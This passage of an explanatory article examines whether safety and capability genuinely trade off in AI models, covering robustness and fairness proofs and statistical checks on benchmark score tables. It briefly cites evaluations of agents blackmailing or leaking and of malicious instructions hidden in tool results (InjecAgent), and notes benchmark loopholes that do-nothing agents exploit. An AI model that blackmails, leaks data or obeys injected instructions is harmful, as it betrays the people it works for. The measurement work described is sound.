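In every row, compute that a developer spends on safety is unavailable for capability, but the trade-off is visible only among developers with nearly equal budgets. In real training, some of the compute that makes a model capable also helps it follow safety rules, and the split is rarely even. The example still shows why a positive correlation across models of all sizes, such as OpenAI's +0.59 in the audit, can't rule out a trade-off.

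A negative correlation among leading models is also hard to interpret. Narrowing a sample to the best models might reveal a real trade-off by removing most of the variation in compute, or create a false one through Berkson's paradox. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which has happened. For models E to H, safety and capability add up to the developer's budget, so selecting by total score would pick the same models as selecting by budget.

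Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping models by training compute instead of by score. Developers choose the amount of compute before any test results exist, so a group of models with similar compute isn't selected for its scores, as long as it includes every model in that range. A negative correlation within such groups would be better evidence of a trade-off than one among top-ranked models. Many companies keep their training compute secret, though, so researchers often have to estimate it. Compute is also an imperfect measure of resources, because better data and methods make newer models more capable for the same amount of compute.

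## When the definition of the goal creates the conflict: robustness, fairness and accuracy

Scoring rules, questions and samples of models can create an apparent trade-off even when everyone agrees on what safety means. A conflict can also come from how the safety goal is defined. Researchers have used formal proofs to debate this for two goals, robustness and fairness. Both debates mostly concern classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photographs or job applications into categories.

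### Standard error and robust error

A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then get it wrong after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Adversarial robustness means keeping the right answer despite such changes. Around each input, researchers define a region that contains every version in which no pixel value has changed by more than a small amount ε. They then compare

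standard error = share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong

robust error = share of inputs for which it gets at least one version in the region wrong.

Robust error can never be lower than standard error, because the region includes the unaltered input. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the relationship as

robust error = standard error + boundary error,

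where boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that some small change would turn into mistakes.

Robust error is the sum of standard error and boundary error. This doesn't establish a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, since standard and robust error could both be zero. If boundary error stays the same, lowering standard error by one point also lowers robust error by one point. There is a trade-off only if, beyond some point, reducing boundary error necessarily raises standard error. The accuracy lost to robustness is the difference in standard accuracy between a model trained for robustness and a similar model trained without it, not the gap between one model's standard and robust accuracy.

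### A provable conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple case in which the limit exists. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and the classifier has to work it out from d + 1 numbers:

first number = y with probability 0.95, otherwise −y

each other number = a draw from a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak number is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can shift every number by 2η = 0.06, the mean moves from 0.03 to −0.03 and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

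Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do much better. If the first number is right with probability p, then against an attack of at least 2η

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × standard error.

For p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

This happens because the first number is misleading in 5% of inputs. To keep its standard error at 1%, a classifier can get at most a fifth of these inputs wrong, so it must follow the weak numbers in the rest. An attack on any of the other 95% produces the same combination, with the first number pointing one way and the weak numbers the other. Even with more training data, the classifier couldn't tell the two cases apart, so it would follow the weak numbers again and get at least four fifths of the attacked inputs wrong.

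It is less clear whether these answers are mistakes. With the numbers above, a typical attacked input whose first number is correct is about 3.5 million times more likely to belong to the other class than to its own. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that, under its definition, such attacks don't produce proper adversarial examples. But a shift of 0.06 is small compared with a first number of 1, and if the label means what a person would see, it hasn't changed. Whether there is a conflict depends on whether the designer intended the label to mean the more probable class or the one a person would see.

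Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the true label does change: they divide a line into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that is right everywhere has a standard error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because a perturbation can move any point into a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% on both measures. Its robust error is lower because, under this definition, giving a neighbouring stripe its correct label counts as an error.

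Their training method, TRADES, lets developers choose a balance. It minimises the average of

φ(f(x)y) + the largest value of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) over all x′ in the region,

where the sign of f(x) is the predicted class and φ is a penalty that shrinks as the number inside it grows. The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises answers that change within the region and makes no use of the true label. In the stripes example, a very large λ leads to the accurate classifier and a very small one to the constant classifier.

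### A different goal for training

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the usual training goal contains a similar fault. During training, a classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the usual robust error is the average over inputs x of

the largest KL(true probabilities at x, model's probabilities at x′),

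where KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The formula compares the model's output for an altered image with the truth about the original. It therefore rewards the same output across the whole region, even where the true probabilities differ.

Suppose two images lie in each other's regions, and the true probability of "cat" is 90% for the first and 70% for the second. A model that outputs 90% and 70% has an average robust error of 0.135. A model that outputs 80% for both has an average robust error of 0.032, although both of its probabilities are wrong.

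Pang and colleagues replace the truth about the original with the truth about the altered image:

the largest KL(true probabilities at x′, model's probabilities at x′).

Under this definition, called SCORE (self-consistent robust error), the exact model has an error of 0 and the constant model has an error of 0.037. The true distribution minimises this error, so with unlimited data the most robust model is also the most accurate.

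Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered images, so researchers can't calculate SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues prove that replacing KL divergence with a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality keeps SCORE within a constant C of the usual error. C is the largest change in the true probabilities within the region, averaged over inputs. Researchers can therefore reduce SCORE by reducing the usual error until it reaches C. Below C, further reductions tend to raise SCORE, because the model's output has become smoother than the true probabilities.

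In practice, the training used a squared distance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this raised the standard accuracy of a TRADES model from 81.5% to 83.8%. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, rose from 49.1% to 49.6%. In a larger network trained with a million extra generated images, standard accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.6% and robust accuracy stayed at about 64%.

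The new definition produced these gains by changing how the models behaved, not by making the test more lenient. The test uses only the most probable class, which is "cat" for both cat images, so the old and new definitions give the same test score as long as small changes don't alter the most probable class. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that limited training data can still cause a trade-off in practice.

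### Limits in real image data

The proof by Tsipras and colleagues applies to photographs only if photographs resemble their example. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other in four collections. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one value. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031. In the other collections the ratio ranged from 3 to 36, after Yang and colleagues removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

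If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also robust to changes of size r. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible member. An image altered by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other. This proves that such a classifier exists, but building it would require knowing every possible member of each class. Yang and colleagues note that the proof does not apply to the example by Tsipras and colleagues, because the bell curves in that example overlap.

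Networks trained on real data fall far short of this. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% standard accuracy and no robust accuracy, while the strongest setting of TRADES gave 84.5% and 48.6%. TRADES therefore lowered standard accuracy by about nine points. But the TRADES network classified 98.9% of its training images correctly, so it had trouble generalising to new images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised its robust accuracy to 52.3% without lowering its standard accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised the standard accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off.

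Uncertain labels may limit accuracy in a way that better training can't fix. Zhang and Sun (2024) point out in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* that human annotators gave uncertain labels to over a third of CIFAR-10 images. The dataset stores only one label per image, so its classes can look well separated even if they overlap. This uncertainty also lowers the highest possible standard accuracy, but robustness adds a further loss by requiring one answer throughout each region, even when the region straddles two classes.

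In recent work, robust models still have lower standard accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports standard accuracies of 50% to 84% for robust models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 93.6% for its reference model. A comparison with ordinary models of the same or similar design also found a substantial loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes lower standard accuracy as "a common trade-off in adversarial training". *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a method that improves both standard and robust accuracy, but it compares the method with earlier robust models, so it doesn't show that the gap with ordinary models has closed.

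### Accuracy measured against biased labels

In the fairness debate, people often disagree about how to define accuracy. Suppose a company has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group are qualified. Its recruiters accepted all 50 qualified applicants from group A but only 30 of the 50 from group B. The company tests three models against the recruiters' decisions.

| Model | Selection rate of B divided by that of A | Accuracy against past decisions | Accuracy against actual qualifications |
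|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the recruiters | 0.6 | 100% | 90% |
| Selects everyone who is qualified | 1.0 | 90% | 100% |
| Copies the recruiters but adds 20 unqualified applicants from B | 1.0 | 90% | 80% |

Making the model fair lowers its accuracy by ten points when accuracy is measured against past decisions. If accuracy is measured against qualifications instead, it can rise or fall by ten points, depending on which of the two fair models is used. Comparing the models with past decisions doesn't reveal which one is better.

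Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this with COMPAS, a set of court records that includes whether defendants reoffended within two years. Because no such data is known to be free of bias, they treated the recorded labels as correct and added simulated bias. They then trained classifiers on the biased labels, varying the pressure to select both groups at equal rates. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the biased labels but more accurate when scored against the original ones. Only the labels used for scoring differed between the two comparisons, so the apparent trade-off was a measurement artifact.

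One objection is that the experiment assumes its conclusion, because Wick and colleagues sampled the data so that each true label was equally common in both groups. They reply that a fair classifier can still be inaccurate, as a random one would be. But when they kept the original difference between the groups, fairness reduced accuracy even on the correct labels when the simulated bias was small, and improved it only when the bias was large.

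The remedy also has to fit the kind of bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) reviews these experiments and observes that giving some training examples more weight corrected for a skewed sample but not for biased labels. Biased labels may be the bigger problem, since *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that they affected fairness considerably more than having too few examples from one group.

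### Conflicts that remain with correct labels

If 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified and 30 of 100 in the other, a perfect classifier selects 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. Under a definition of fairness that requires equal selection rates, the classifier would have to make at least 20 mistakes. Equal opportunity, a different definition, requires only that qualified people in both groups have the same chance of selection, and the perfect classifier meets that requirement.

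Equal opportunity can still conflict with accuracy when the information about one group is worse. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with exam scores, assuming that all labels are correct. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average, and half of each group is qualified.

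The most accurate pass marks are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the other group. They wrongly reject 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the other. Lowering the other group's pass mark to 2 makes the rejection rates equal, but it raises the share of unqualified people in that group who pass from 6.7% to 15.9% and lowers accuracy for the group from 93.3% to 90.9%. Raising the advantaged group's pass mark to 2.5 would also make the rates equal, but it would lower that group's accuracy from 97.7% to 96.3%. Dutta and colleagues prove, using an approximation to error rates, that this conflict arises whenever qualified and unqualified people are harder to tell apart in one group than in the other.

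Better information reduces the conflict between fairness and accuracy. In the paper's example, adding a second test on which the disadvantaged group's unqualified members average 1 and its qualified members average 2 would raise accuracy under the equal-opportunity rule from 90.9% to 92.7%. The accuracy lost to fairness in that group would shrink from 2.4 points to 1.6.

A real conflict can also be too small to matter. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that can help only a limited number of people or projects. In Johnson County, Kansas, a model chose 500 people at risk of jail for mental health outreach. Among people who were later jailed, white people were initially 40% to 100% more likely than Black people to be on the list. The researchers used earlier data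 to set a separate cut-off for each group, keeping the list at 500. When they tested the cut-offs on later data, the two groups' chances were nearly equal.

In all four programmes, the share of correct selections changed by no more than one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant. People near the cut-off have similar predicted risks, so swapping some of them probably changes few correct selections. However, the result is based on recorded outcomes, and a jail booking depends on policing as well as on a person's need for help.

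### When a new definition is legitimate

A new definition can make any trade-off disappear. For example, if robustness meant giving the right answer to unaltered inputs, it could never conflict with standard accuracy. Dutta and colleagues prove the less obvious result that, for a fair classifier that is less accurate than it could be on the given data, there is some "ideal" data on which it would be the most accurate choice. In the exam example, the ideal data would have unqualified people in the disadvantaged group averaging 0 instead of 1. Because such data always exist and more than one version may fit, finding one is not evidence that the original data were biased.

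A redefinition is legitimate only if the new definition matches what people wanted from the start. To test this, researchers can collect cases where the old and new definitions give different results and ask the people who rely on the system which result is right, without telling them which models score better under each definition. If they side with the new definition, the old one was measuring the wrong thing, but if they side with the old one, the redefinition has only lowered the standard.

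Pang and colleagues object that the old definition penalises a model for reporting a 70% chance of a cat when the true chance is 70%. Hardly anyone who wants accurate probabilities would agree with that penalty.

Probabilistic robustness, the subject of Zhang and Sun's paper, is harder to judge. It lets a classifier fail on a small share κ of each region, which raises the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach. The disputed cases are images that only a few of the possible changes would turn into mistakes. An engineer worried about random camera noise might accept them, but an attacker will search for exactly those changes. By Zhang and Sun's formula, the best classifier is safe against every change only up to a size of

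ε × (1 − (2κ)^(1/n)),

where n is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values and κ = 10%, this is about 1/1,900 of ε. The new definition therefore suits protection against noise but not against attackers.

The same test applies to a chatbot's partial answers, which count as safe under a score based on safe responses but not under one based on refusals. If people who want to prevent misuse judge such an answer safe, counting it as safe corrects the score.

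Some disputes require evidence as well as opinions about goals. In the hiring example, the disputed cases are the 20 applicants from group B whom a fair model would add to the recruiters' choices. The company could ask new assessors to review their applications without knowing their group. If the assessors find them qualified, the drop in accuracy from 100% to 90% came from the biased labels, but if not, the recruiters were right and the lost accuracy is real.

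## Statistical checks on scores already collected

Trade-off claims usually reach readers as a finished table of models and scores, and most readers can't rerun the models. They can still check whether the scoring produced the negative correlation and how much they can conclude from the models in the table. The eight checks below start with the scoring, because adding models doesn't fix a faulty comparison.

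### A worked example

Three hypothetical developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each have a small, a medium and a large model. A researcher gives all nine models the same 200 science questions, each with four options, and lets them answer "I don't know". Capability is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Safety is the share it doesn't answer incorrectly, so an abstention counts as safe.

| Model | Right (capability) | Wrong | Abstained | Not wrong (safety) |
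|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash small | 24% | 16% | 60% | 84% |
| Ash medium | 28% | 14% | 58% | 86% |
| Ash large | 32% | 12% | 56% | 88% |
| Birch small | 31% | 35% | 34% | 65% |
| Birch medium | 35% | 33% | 32% | 67% |
| Birch large | 39% | 29% | 32% | 71% |
| Cedar small | 40% | 56% | 4% | 44% |
| Cedar medium | 43% | 53% | 4% | 47% |
| Cedar large | 47% | 49% | 4% | 51% |

Capability and safety have a rank correlation of −0.72, with a p-value of about 0.04. A paper could report this as a significant trade-off.

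### Score a program that does nothing

The quickest check is to work out, from the scoring rules alone, what a program would score if it did nothing, refused everything or answered at random. If such a program beats real models, the score partly rewards something other than what it is named for.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) makes this a condition for trusting any headline score f:

f(program that does nothing) + ε ≤ f(reference agent),

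where ε is some margin above zero. Its example is an agent that converts database code from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL. One score compared the behaviour of the old and new code, and it gave full marks when neither produced any output. The old code produced none in 11 of the first 20 cases. An empty conversion outscored the agent on every headline score published up to that point.

An agent can also pass tasks by doing nothing on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents mainly by checking the state of a database after the conversation. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In one airline task, the customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct response leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

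In the worked example, a program that always abstains scores 100% on safety, higher than all nine models, and 0% on capability. One that always guesses scores 25% on both. For every four questions on which a program that knows nothing abstains instead of guessing, it loses one right answer on average and avoids three wrong ones, so it gains 3 points of safety for each point of capability lost. From Cedar's models to Ash's, average safety rises by 38.7 points and average capability falls by 15.3, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. The supposed trade-off therefore looks much like the one a program without any knowledge would face.

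A total score can pass this check and still contain a fault. The motionless robot that Jiang used on VLA-Arena received no penalty for falls because it never completed a task. The fault appeared in the separate record of which objects had fallen. It's safer to check every part of a score as well as the total.

### Separate the questions

If the same questions contribute to both scores, chance affects both. Removing this effect requires results for each question. A researcher can then split the questions randomly into halves, calculate safety on one half and capability on the other, and average the correlation over many splits. The right comparison for this average is the correlation when both scores are calculated on the same half, because a shorter test is noisier, which by itself weakens a correlation.

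In the earlier case, every refusal counts as safe and unhelpful, so the two scores have a correlation of −1. If every model has the same 30% chance of refusing any question, the models' refusal counts differ only by luck. When safety is scored on one half of the questions and helpfulness on the other, the average correlation drops to zero, which shows that the original correlation came from scoring both on the same responses.

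Splitting the questions into separate halves removes only the part of the correlation that comes from chance. If the models' underlying refusal rates differ with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the correlation across halves of 50 questions each is still about −0.71, because a model that refuses often on one half tends to refuse often on the other.

The worked example has this problem. If chance affects each answer independently, the Pearson correlation between the two scores would be about −0.69 when both use the same 100 questions and about −0.78 when each uses a separate half. Splitting the questions makes the negative correlation slightly stronger because a lucky guess raises both scores when they share questions. The correlation comes from differences in how often the models abstain, which remain however the questions are split.

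### Simulate models that have no trade-off

When one quantity enters both scores, the scores will be correlated even without a trade-off. A researcher can estimate this baseline correlation by simulating sets of models with unrelated traits, scoring them with the actual rules, and computing the correlation in each set. If the observed correlation is typical of the simulated ones, the scoring is enough to explain it.

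For the nine models, a simple version goes as follows:

1. Estimate each model's knowledge as its right answers plus a quarter of its abstentions, which is what it would score on average if it guessed instead of abstaining.
2. Shuffle the nine abstention rates among the nine models, so that caution has nothing to do with knowledge.
3. Recalculate the scores. With abstention rate A, capability is knowledge − A/4 and safety is knowledge + 3A/4.
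4. Calculate the rank correlation, and repeat with new shuffles.

Shuffling the abstention rates among the models gives correlations that average about −0.70, almost the same as the observed −0.72. No shuffle can produce a correlation closer to zero than −0.25. The three models given the highest abstention rates always get the three highest safety scores, and always get fewer right answers than the three given the lowest rates.

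The shuffle should come before the scoring, but many researchers shuffle the finished scores instead. *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains that such a test is exact for the hypothesis that two quantities are independent, and that shuffling one of them destroys any dependence between them. Shuffling finished scores therefore also removes any dependence that the scoring rule created, so the simulated correlations centre on zero and the artifact looks significant.

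Testing a correlation against zero can reverse the conclusion when both quantities include the same measurement. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, analysed 47 gum lesions whose depth dentists had measured before and after surgery. Initial depth correlated at 0.354 with the percentage reduction in depth. This was significantly different from zero (p = 0.015), which suggested that deeper lesions improved proportionally more. But the percentage reduction is itself calculated from initial depth. When Tu simulated lesions whose percentage improvement didn't depend on initial depth, the correlation averaged 0.64, and 95% of the simulated values lay between 0.41 and 0.78. The observed correlation was below that range, so deeper lesions had improved proportionally less.

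The same problem arises for anyone who asks whether more capable models lose more from safety training and correlates each model's score before training with its change. If the scores before and after have the same spread and a correlation of r with each other, the expected correlation is

−√((1 − r)/2),

which is −0.71 for r = 0 and still −0.22 for r = 0.9. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on recovery after strokes, describes a remedy known as Oldham's method. It correlates the change with the average of the two scores, and the result is zero whenever the spread is the same before and after.

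Simulations can also include other sources of error. For refusals, the simulated models can share one d' and differ only in their threshold c. If a test has a ceiling, or a leaderboard admitted only models with a high total score, the simulation can apply the same ceiling or cutoff.

However, the result depends on the assumptions being correct. In the worked example, the models might have got more than a quarter of the questions they abstained from right, and the only way to find out is to make them answer. Even if the scores match the simulation, a real trade-off could exist alongside the artifact.

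### Rescore the same answers

There are often several defensible ways to score the same answers. A reader who has the recorded answers, or just the counts of each outcome, can try each method and see how often the correlation between safety and capability changes sign.

Three definitions of capability and two of safety seem reasonable for the nine models. Capability can be the number of right answers, that number plus a quarter of a point for each abstention to make up for the guesses that a cautious model forgoes, or the number of right answers divided by the number of questions attempted. Safety can be the share of questions without a wrong answer, or the share of abstentions among the questions that a model doesn't get right.

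| Capability score | Correlation with "not wrong" | Correlation with "abstains when not right" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers over all questions | −0.72 | −0.75 |
| Right answers plus a quarter point per abstention | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Right answers over attempted questions | +0.98 | +0.95 |

The relationship between the safety and capability scores is strongly negative, absent or strongly positive, depending on how the capability score counts abstentions. The strongly positive results are no more trustworthy than the negative ones, because the capability and safety scores again share a term: wrong answers lower both accuracy over attempted questions and the two safety scores. The middle row is the fairest for a four-option test.

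Wang and colleagues rescored their own data using four metrics. Across 18 models, the adjusted correlation between R-Judge scores and avoiding blackmail and leaking was +0.41 when R-Judge was scored by specificity, +0.19 by balanced accuracy, −0.29 by F1 and −0.46 by recall. They treat the relationship as exploratory, and results that vary this much don't support a stronger claim.

Scores on InjecAgent, the test with malicious instructions hidden in tool results, also depend on how invalid responses are counted. Llama 3.1 8B gave valid responses to only 116 of the 300 items. Its score for resisting the instructions was 31.9% among valid responses, 12.3% if every invalid response counted as a successful attack, and 73.7% if every invalid response counted as safe. More capable models gave valid responses more often (a correlation of +0.55), so counting invalid responses as safe favours weaker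 models. Still, InjecAgent's adjusted correlations with task success, avoiding blackmail and resisting jailbreaks were positive under all three counting methods, ranging from 0.09 to 0.40.

A sign that stays the same across conventions is reassuring only if the conventions differ on the point in dispute. Otherwise, they may all share a flaw, such as reliance on the same inaccurate grader. It also helps to list the conventions before calculating anything, because an author who tries many can easily find one that gives the preferred sign.

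### Correct for unreliable scores

Noise in the scores usually weakens a correlation, so a real trade-off may look smaller than it is. Charles Spearman's correction from 1904 estimates the correlation between scores without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of safety × reliability of capability).

A test's reliability is the expected correlation between scores on two versions of it with different questions. One can estimate it by splitting the test in half, correlating models' scores on the two halves to get h, and calculating 2h/(1 + h), which estimates the reliability of the full test.

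Most of Wang and colleagues' tests had a reliability of 0.96 or above. The exception was the test of blackmail and leaking, whose two halves correlated at 0.54, which gives a reliability of 0.70. With a reliability of about 0.97 for capability, the correction would change the correlation between this test and capability from −0.44 to −0.53 among the first 21 models, and from −0.16 to −0.19 among all 40. However, one half of the test consisted of blackmail scenarios and the other of leaking scenarios. A model might do one and not the other, and the correction would wrongly treat that difference as noise.

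The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) reports simulations of psychological tests with realistic noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and a tenth were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Testing more people doesn't fix the low reliability. Rouder and colleagues point out that the number of trials per person determines how far noise pulls the correlation towards zero, so a large study with short tests gives a precise but badly biased estimate. For AI models, the equivalent fix is to ask each model more questions rather than to test more models.

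A worse problem arises when the same error affects both scores. For example, if a server cuts off long responses, a model may fail its tasks and also fail to finish anything harmful. Wang and colleagues excluded MiniMax-M3 from the blackmail comparison because its outputs were truncated. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that reusing questions or judges also produces correlated errors.

Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, extend Spearman's formula to this case. If the shared error raises one score and lowers the other, and both traits vary equally across models,

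observed correlation = (true correlation − g) / (1 + u + g),

where g is the variance of the shared error and u that of each score's separate error, both relative to the variance of the trait. Suppose the true correlation is +0.2, g is 0.5 and there is no separate error. The observed correlation is then −0.2. If a new run would bring new errors, each score has a reliability of 1/1.5 = 0.67, and Spearman's correction turns −0.2 into −0.3. It moves the estimate further from the truth.

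One way around this is to calculate the safety score from one half of the questions and the capability score from the other before correcting for measurement error, as long as the errors in the two halves are unrelated. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of yeast genes, similarly uses repeated measurements to estimate reliability, and its correction works because unrelated errors cancel on average.

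Correcting for noise cannot reveal a scoring artifact. In the worked example, reliability is about 0.80 for capability and 0.97 for safety, so Spearman's formula strengthens the Pearson correlation from −0.82 to −0.93. Yet the whole relationship may come from how the researcher scored abstentions.

### Compare models from the same developer

Readers can check whether differences between developers drive the correlation if they know who made each model. They compute the correlation within each developer's models and average the results, giving more weight to developers with more models. If the pooled correlation disappears or changes sign within developers, it is a case of Simpson's paradox.

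The rank correlation is +1 within each of Ash, Birch and Cedar, compared with −0.72 overall, so the negative correlation comes from the developers' different abstention rates. The +1 correlations don't show that knowledge makes models safer. Safety here equals right answers plus abstentions, so the two scores have to rise together when a developer's models all abstain about equally often.

Models from one developer are also not independent evidence, since they share training data, methods and safety policies. *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (2019) shows that when observations of each of two quantities are dependent, the quantities can appear strongly associated even if they are unrelated. The association is positive in some samples and negative in others, averaging zero across samples. In any one sample it can be far from zero, and a larger sample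 may not bring it closer.

A rough remedy is to resample whole developers. The analyst draws as many developers as there are in the table, allowing repeats, includes all of each drawn developer's models, and recalculates the correlation. The spread of correlations over many resamples gives an interval. With three developers, one resample in nine contains the same developer three times and gives a correlation of +1. The 95% interval for the worked example runs from −0.72 to +1, so the p-value of 0.04 greatly overstated the evidence. Three developers are too few to establish anything, and they make even this interval crude.

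Models with missing scores can affect a result as much as related models can. Two models in the audit by Wang and colleagues had no usable AgentHarm score. When the researchers gave both a safety score of 0.90, the lower end of the interval for AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance fell from 0.17 to −0.22.

Comparing models from the same developer can also miss a real trade-off. If all the models within each developer are equally cautious, their scores can't be used to estimate how much capability would be lost by making them more cautious.

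### Count the models

A reader who knows nothing but the number of models can still judge how much a correlation means. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation ρ at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

For ρ = 0.4, z is 0.424 and n is 47, the same sample size that *The Postural Stability Measures Most Related to Aging* reports for a study of balance. Detecting a correlation of 0.6 takes 20 models, 0.3 takes 85 and 0.2 takes 194. Rank correlations need slightly more. These figures assume independent models, so 47 models from a handful of developers provide less evidence than the formula suggests.

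With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off among their first seven models, but the correlation was −0.64, too weak to meet this threshold. The threshold falls to 0.70 for nine models, 0.45 for 20 and 0.31 for 40.

High thresholds for significance also inflate reported correlations. If the true correlation is −0.4, a study of seven models can find a significant negative result only if it overestimates the correlation's strength by a factor of about two. Small published studies with significant results will therefore tend to overstate trade-offs.

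### Test whether the correlation is too small to matter

A non-significant correlation between safety and capability scores doesn't rule out a trade-off. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* describes such a result as an absence of evidence, since a small or noisy sample can hide a real effect. Showing that safety and capability are unrelated requires a different test.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest effect of interest in advance and testing whether the true effect is smaller. For correlations, let Δ be the smallest one that would matter. The researcher converts the observed correlation r to z with the formula above, calculates

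z − 1.645/√(n − 3) and z + 1.645/√(n − 3),

and converts both ends back into correlations. If this 90% interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ, the data rule out a correlation as large as Δ in either direction. To rule out only a trade-off, the lower end is enough.

Among Wang and colleagues' 40 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaking is −0.16, with an interval from −0.41 to +0.11. If Δ is 0.3, the test fails because the interval extends below −0.3, so the data don't establish whether there is a trade-off. In the worked example, giving a quarter point for each abstention brings the correlation to 0.00, but with nine models the interval still runs from about −0.6 to +0.6.

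Even if the true correlation is exactly zero, a study needs 93 independent models for an 80% chance of passing the test when Δ is 0.3. The test also becomes unreliable in small samples. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* cites simulations in which the usual version missed its intended error rate when both the sample and Δ were small.

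Choosing Δ is also difficult, because a correlation doesn't measure how much capability a safer model would lose. If capability fell by half a point for every ten-point gain in safety across the models in a table, the correlation would still be −1.

### Adjustments that create a correlation

Researchers often adjust for other variables when they doubt a correlation. This helps when the variable influences both scores, as training compute does, but other adjustments make the estimate worse.

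One mistake is to control for something that depends on both safety and capability. Suppose the two are unrelated and have equal variance, and users' ratings of a model depend on their sum plus other qualities that vary as much as the two combined. Among models with the same rating, the safer ones tend to be less capable or worse in other ways. Adjusting for ratings therefore produces a correlation of −0.33 between safety and capability, even though they are unrelated. Selecting models by their rating can create a false correlation in the same way, which is known as Berkson's paradox.

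It also makes no sense to control for capability when capability is one of the two quantities being compared. Using a second capability test as the control removes most of what the first one measures and leaves mostly noise and the peculiarities of one test. Wang and colleagues' adjustment for general knowledge is sound in most of their comparisons because they were relating one kind of safe behaviour to another.

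Adjusting for the right variable can still leave a misleading correlation if that variable is measured poorly. An appendix to *A single determinant for the rate of yeast protein evolution* analyzes the case where one quantity drives two others and the researcher adjusts for a noisy measurement of it. For example, if training compute raises one score and lowers another, with no other connection between them, and each score has independent noise with a quarter of the variance that compute contributes, their correlation is −0.80. Adjusting for the true compute would reduce it to zero. If the researcher has only estimates of compute, with an error variance half that of compute itself, the adjusted correlation is still −0.57, which looks like a trade-off that compute doesn't explain.

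Studies that compare scores before and after training face a related problem. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* simulated people who had no true change between two measurements. Adjusting for the initial value still often produced a significant effect of another variable on the change. The effect was the same when the simulation ran from the later measurement to the earlier one, so the same data seemed to show both an increase and a decrease. A researcher who finds, after adjusting for the initial score, that capable models lose more from safety training can swap "before" and "after" and check whether the same data also seem to show that they lose less.

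### Which check fits which suspicion

| Suspected problem | Check | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| A score rewards inaction or blanket refusal | Score a program that does nothing, refuses everything or answers at random | The program beats real models |
| Luck on the same questions affects both scores | Calculate the scores on separate halves | The correlation shrinks towards zero |
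| One quantity enters both formulas, a test has a ceiling, or a leaderboard admitted only some models | Simulate models with unrelated traits under the same rules | The simulated correlations are about as negative as the observed one |
| Abstentions, invalid responses or partial answers favour one side | Rescore the same answers under every defensible convention | The sign changes |
| Noisy tests hide part of a relationship | Apply Spearman's correction, if the errors are separate | The corrected correlation is clearly stronger |
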